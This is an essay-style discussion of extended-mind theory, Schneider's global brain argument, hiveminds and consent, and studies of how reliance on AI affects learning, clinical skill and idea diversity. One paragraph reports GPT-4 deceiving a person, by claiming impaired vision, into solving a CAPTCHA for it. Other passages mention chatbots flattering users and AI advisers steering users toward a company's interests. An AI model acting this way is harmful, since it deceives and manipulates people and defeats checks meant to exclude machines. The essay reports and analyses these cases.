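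The condition about automatic belief implies that extending a mind with AI does not always improve it. Oddly, the system becomes part of a user's mind if she believes whatever it tells her, but not if she checks every answer.

The implants of 2026 mainly turn intended movements into commands. They store no beliefs, so at most they extend processing. A better case is Diva, an imaginary woman Clark described in 2009. Brain damage has left her unable to do division, and a chip restores the ability. It seems natural to say the chip does part of her thinking, and it shouldn't matter if engineers moved it outside her head and connected it wirelessly. Some critics object that laptops and notebooks reach the brain only through the senses, and that healthy people cope without them. This objection is fairly persuasive against phones but weak against Diva's chip.

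Clark and Chalmers also noted that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Burning Otto's notebook would be closer to injuring him than to taking his property. Otto controls his notebook, but the company behind a personal AI can alter its notes, delete them or charge more for access to them.

### Schneider's argument

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that people who connect to a sufficiently capable AI network become part of it. Her Global Brain Argument has four premises:

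1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent". This covers both superintelligent systems and "savants", which greatly surpass people in some ways and fall short in others.
2. At least one hyperintelligent AI is a global brain, an adaptive system that spans the internet and includes the leading apps and search engines or cooperates with them.
3. People become two-way nodes in this system, sending it information and receiving feedback.
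4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider's global brain is different from Heylighen's. There could be several, and a company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, could own one. Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it and autonomous if it sets its own goals. She does not claim that it would be conscious.

She considers the first premise already true because chatbots can draw on much of the internet to answer a question in seconds, though they also invent facts and flatter their users. She also argues that an AI could become superintelligent without ever matching all of a human's abilities, since no developer would remove a superhuman skill to make a system more like a person. The premise looks safer after the mathematical results of 2026. But "hyperintelligent" covers everything from a chatbot that makes up references to a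 machine that outperforms every expert, so the premise gives little indication of how powerful a global brain would be.

Schneider is less certain of the second premise. Writing in January 2025, she expected it to become true within five to ten years if it wasn't already. Her main reason is commercial. Google gains by connecting its email, maps, search and documents, and customers want phones that can unlock and track their cars. More general AI makes such connections easier. This is a good reason to expect closer links between services, but links alone do not make an intelligent system. Google, for example, pushes Gmail users to store attachments in its own cloud mainly to keep them as customers.

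Schneider thinks phones and social media are enough to satisfy the third premise. A camera pointed at a beach is a one-way node, because it sends pictures and receives nothing that changes it. Someone scrolling through a feed sends information with every pause and click, and an algorithm uses it to choose the next post, which affects what that person does next. According to Schneider, platforms favour emotional posts because they keep people online longer, and these posts tend to reinforce what users already believe. She worries that chatbots that have information about a person's weaknesses could do this more effectively. Much of her evidence is laboratory research on how vividly people remember upsetting things, which does not measure how far a feed changes anyone's opinions. But the premise requires only a two-way loop, which clearly exists.

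Schneider adds that parts lose freedom when they form a larger system, an effect that some researchers call "dissolvence". Single cells can divide whenever conditions allow, but cells in a body have to limit their division, and in return the body can do things that no single cell could. Turchin had described the same transition with more enthusiasm. One of Schneider's everyday examples is an office that edits everything in Google Docs. An employee who dislikes the service cannot really refuse to use it, because she has to do her job.

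Losing some freedom can be worthwhile, as when all drivers keep to the same side of the road. Cells benefit from giving up independence because nearly all the cells in a body share the same genes, so what helps the body helps copies of their genes. A social media user and an advertising company have no comparable common interest. Whether people gain from joining a network therefore depends a good deal on who owns it and how it makes money.

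### Networks without an owner or an edge

Somebody can be held responsible for a leashed global brain, but Schneider is also concerned about "megasystems", which form when the services of many firms interact and which no company or government has authority over. Each firm may test its own model carefully, but the models can still affect one another in ways that nobody tested. She compares the usual approach of studying models one at a time to studying one bird to explain a flock. Tomašev and colleagues described a similar problem in their patchwork of agents, but Schneider includes ordinary people in the system, so its mistakes can change what they believe.

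Her evidence that such systems will get out of control is fairly weak. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which teams of simple agents played hide-and-seek and learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage. Competing agents can evidently find strategies their designers did not expect. But every agent in that experiment had a clear goal and learned over many millions of games, while rival companies' services might interact for years without ever pursuing a shared goal.

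The other difficulty is knowing which network one has joined, which Schneider calls the network identification problem. Several networks can use the same app, each for a different purpose, and governments may secretly draw on commercial services to build "shadow megasystems". Suppose a runner installs an app to record her routes. The developer uses her data to improve its maps, an advertiser uses it to guess her income, and an intelligence agency uses it to locate a military base where she trains. She belongs to three systems but knows of only one. Even experts might be unable to tell her where each begins and ends.

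This matters more for consent than for the argument itself, because the runner can agree to an app's terms but can't meaningfully agree to join a system she has no way of discovering. Deleting the app would not necessarily remove her from the other systems.

### Is a feedback loop enough?

The fourth premise follows almost automatically from Schneider's definitions, since her global brain includes its nodes and people can be nodes. The word "brain" goes further, suggesting that people who join become part of a mind.

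A two-way loop between people and a network does not show that the people are part of a mind. Drivers slow down when traffic lights change, and sensors in the road change the lights when cars queue. The drivers are part of this traffic system, but nobody thinks it has a mind. To support the claim, one would have to show that the whole system thinks and that the people do some of its thinking.

One way to test whether a person does part of a system's thinking is to remove her and see what the system can no longer do. Clark and Chalmers apply this test to tools. Taking away Otto's notebook would reduce what he can do, much as damage to his brain would. A woman who loses her phone may forget appointments and get lost, but a social network with three billion users would work the same without her. By this test, her phone is more plausibly part of her mind than she is part of a global brain.

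However, a brain also works without any particular neuron, so a fairer test would remove everyone who contributes in the same way. Without any users, a recommendation system would have no data and nothing to do. But this dependence alone doesn't make users part of the system's mind. A weather forecaster would have nothing to do without weather, and clouds are not part of the forecaster's mind. Most people on social media are like the clouds, because the system predicts their behaviour and they do very little of the predicting.

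Schneider gives a better example, though for a different purpose. GPT-4 once got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out machines, by claiming to have impaired vision. For a minute or so, that person did work that the AI's plan required, with no idea what he was contributing to. If a global brain ever has human parts in a strong sense, many of them may be just as unaware of their role.

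Schneider does not think that using a laptop connected to a global brain extends a person's mind, although she thinks a well-integrated implant could. Her argument therefore allows for people to be part of a larger system without their minds being extended.

### Four ways of being connected

A person can use a network, be influenced by it, share thoughts through it, or merge with others into one subject, and several of these can be true at once. Distinguishing these relations makes the ethical questions easier to answer.

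| Connection | Privacy | Responsibility | Consent | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a network | The provider sees her requests | She answers for what she does with the results | She can decide each time | She needs an alternative |
| Being influenced by it | The provider also learns what persuades her | Whoever designed the influence shares the blame | Doubtful if she doesn't notice the influence | Changed beliefs and habits stay with her |
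| Sharing thoughts through it | Others may receive thoughts she didn't mean to send | It may be unclear who started an idea | Everyone connected has to keep agreeing | She can disconnect, but the others remember |
| Merging into one subject | The merged mind keeps no secrets from itself | It falls on the merged subject while that exists | Only the earlier people can give it | There may be nobody left to leave |

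People who use a system can very easily come to be influenced by it. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, point out that a company could design an AI adviser to steer users towards choices that suit its own business, and users would experience this as advice. They also mention that an employer or an army can pressure people to accept a device, so a signed form is weak evidence of consent. Some Chinese schools have already tried headbands meant to measure pupils' attention, although critics doubt that such devices work reliably.

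Sharing thoughts raises problems even with simple equipment. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu imagine a therapy patient, Sarah, who wears a band of electrodes, as does her partner. Software recognises a few of her thoughts, such as "yes", "no" and "I love you", and plays them in his ear in her voice. While she talks to her therapist, warmth in her palm signals that he is imagining holding her hand. Zohny and Savulescu ask what confidentiality means in such a session. Sarah has agreed to the connection, but her therapist, whom her partner has never met, also learns anything she learns about his moods.

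The link also complicates responsibility. Erler and Müller ask whether someone is fully to blame if an automatic thought she could hardly have prevented sets off a harmful command. People ordinarily have many passing impulses and answer only for the ones they act on. An interface that acts on impulses removes the chance to stop oneself, so its designers should at least require a deliberate signal before it does anything irreversible.

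In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) show that it can be unclear who is responsible for a decision even when no brain device is involved. They describe software that combines small judgements from thousands of people into a decision that none of them made and perhaps none could explain. Philosophers usually say that people act together only if each intends the joint action and knows that the others do too. But Lyreskog and colleagues note that in the experiment where three monkeys moved a virtual arm together, no monkey knew the others existed. They conclude that shared intentions are a poor guide to who has acted in such networks.

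Merging is harder to imagine, but there are real cases somewhat like it. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins whose brains connect at the thalamus, a structure that relays signals from the senses. Each reports seeing what the other sees, and Krista reacts to foods she dislikes when Tatiana eats them. They are still two people with different tastes in food, so sharing experiences, even very closely, does not automatically produce one subject. Surgery that separates the two halves of a brain suggests that dividing one brain might produce two subjects. When researchers asked a boy who had had this operation what he wanted to be, the answer from one half of his brain was a racing driver and the answer from the other was a draughtsman.

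Zohny and Savulescu think the speed of a merger matters. If two people's memories, plans and characters blended overnight, both old identities might end, which would be a kind of death. If the change took decades, each stage could be closely connected to the one before, as a person at sixty is to the same person at fifty. Schneider also warns, in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), that enhancing a brain may cost people their identity. A slow merger is safer for identity, but it makes it harder to tell when someone consented, because no single step seems large enough to refuse.

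Suppose two people merge, commit a crime and then disconnect. Lyreskog and colleagues ask whether both are guilty, whether they share one guilt, or whether the guilty party has ceased to exist. They suggest treating a merged mind as one individual if nobody can separate it. If separation is possible, its former members might be responsible for whatever they intended or could have foreseen. Foresight seems the more useful standard because it applies before the merger, while two separate people can still decide against it. The law similarly holds drunk drivers responsible for a decision they made while sober.

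### The case for a hivemind

In *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, Danaher and Petersen think people should be more open to the idea of merging, which most find frightening. They define a hivemind broadly as any group of people that forms a further agent of some moral importance, so a close couple or a well-run team might qualify. In a hivemind in the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the group and no longer matter separately. Groups can become more unified by sharing beliefs and plans, by sharing experiences, or both. Danaher and Petersen imagine a polite version of the Borg, the alien collective in *Star Trek*, which visits Earth and asks each person whether they would like to join.

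Some writers argue that people today should expect some of their own values to be wrong, because most Europeans of the 1700s accepted slavery and other practices that their descendants find appalling. Individualism could be one of those mistaken values, since it developed over several centuries in Europe and matters less in many other traditions. This is a fair argument for keeping an open mind, but the example of slavery supports individualism. Abolishing slavery and giving women legal rights were improvements largely because they protected individuals whom earlier societies had treated as belonging to somebody else.

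Danaher and Petersen then suggest that a hivemind might offer greater intimacy. Lovers and friends try to overcome the barriers between them, and shared experience could remove those barriers altogether. The obvious objection is that intimacy needs two people. Danaher and Petersen reply that members of a moderate hivemind would keep some separateness, and that the desire for closeness does not itself set a limit on how close people should become. The first reply is convincing, but it only supports a moderate hivemind, because someone who had completely merged with her husband would no longer have a separate person to be close to.

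Their argument from problem-solving has a similar limit. Modern science needs large teams, and often no single author understands a whole paper. Danaher and Petersen infer that people will need ever greater unity of thought to keep making progress. But groups that solve hard problems benefit from members who know different things and make different mistakes. Better communication would help a laboratory coordinate its experiments, but if its members came to share every belief, none of them could point out a design flaw that the others had missed.

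They also hope that people would become less selfish once they stopped seeing themselves as separate. They draw on Buddhist thought and on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that personal identity is a much shallower fact than people assume. That could work if everyone joined the same hivemind. If there were two or more, each could be as selfish towards the others as people are now, and much more powerful than any person. Members of a nation can already be loyal to one another and indifferent to everyone outside it.

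Finally, Danaher and Petersen suggest that joining something larger could make life more meaningful and perhaps much longer, since organisations often outlive their founders. But an organisation's survival does not extend its founder's life. A member would survive in a hivemind only if it preserved enough of what made her the person she was, and a hivemind of the narrow kind, by definition, does not.

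The main objection from individuality comes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. She argues that a human body can do only one thing at a time, so the desires inside it have to be reconciled in a single plan, and this makes each body a natural unit of agency. Danaher and Petersen reply that the constraint is technological and may disappear. They also cite the philosopher Galen Strawson, who says he has no strong sense of being the same self over time. Strawson's experience does little to answer Korsgaard, because even someone who feels like a new person each morning has to choose what their body does. But Danaher and Petersen are right about technology, because if one plan controlled several bodies, Korsgaard's own reasoning would favour treating them as one agent.

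Autonomy is a more difficult problem. Danaher and Petersen insist that joining must be voluntary, which is partly how they distinguish their ideal from communist and nationalist regimes. Some critics compare consenting to a hivemind with consenting to slavery. Danaher and Petersen reply that a moderate hivemind could let people leave, and that a complete one, unlike slavery, would leave no individual to suffer the loss of freedom. They consider joining a complete hivemind closer to choosing euthanasia, and argue that people who accept euthanasia as a choice should accept joining as one too. They advise trying a milder version first.

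The comparison shows how strict the standard for consent would have to be. Doctors who help patients die usually look for signs that relatives or money troubles have influenced the decision. A hivemind that solved problems faster than anyone else would put pressure on whole professions and countries to join. Heylighen expected the global brain's advantages to leave other groups little choice but to join. Even if the polite Borg never threatened anyone, people who refused might be left without work.

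### What people can do without the AI

The freedom to leave a network is also worth less if people have lost the abilities they would need outside it. Nobody can yet study this in a hivemind, but researchers have studied what happens when people who use AI have to work without it.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who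 had practised without AI, so the harm came mostly from letting pupils ask for answers.

Adults can also learn less when AI helps them with a new skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored much higher than those who let it write the code. The study was small and measured learning over about an hour, so it does not show what happens over a career.

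The best-known evidence on experienced workers comes from four Polish clinics. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced an AI system. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. This drop is consistent with doctors having come to rely on the AI to notice growths. But the study did not assign patients at random, and the clinics were doing many more examinations in the later period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

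These results fit the extended-mind argument surprisingly well, since Clark and Chalmers predicted that removing an external part of someone's thinking would reduce what she could do. Erler and Müller distinguish a tool that does a task for a person from an enhancement that improves her own abilities, and the ordinary chatbot was clearly a tool. Whether this reliance matters depends on how likely the tool is to become unavailable. Few people regret being unable to multiply large numbers in their heads, because a calculator is nearly always to hand, but a doctor whose AI fails during an examination has to treat the patient without it.

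Studies of how varied people's ideas are have more direct relevance to the network hypothesis, because a group benefits from members who think differently. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, reanalysed experiments in which people had thought up ideas with or without the chatbot. In 37 of 45 comparisons, the ideas from people using ChatGPT were significantly more alike. When people had to invent a toy using a fan and a brick, only 6 per cent of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of those produced without it. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

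People who use different companies' models may still get similar advice. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested dozens of language models on open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. By the formula for correlated errors, if shared AI advice raised the correlation between people's errors from 0.1 to 0.25, the average of even an enormous crowd's estimates would be only as accurate as the average of four independent people's estimates, down from ten.

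*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026), the largest study, examined 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. As a group, however, they covered a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics, and follow-up papers engaged with one another 22 per cent less. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which could explain some of the difference in output, and most of the papers predate chatbots. AI also works best where data are plentiful, which could draw researchers towards the same established problems. Each scientist would then have a good reason to use AI even if science as a whole explored less.
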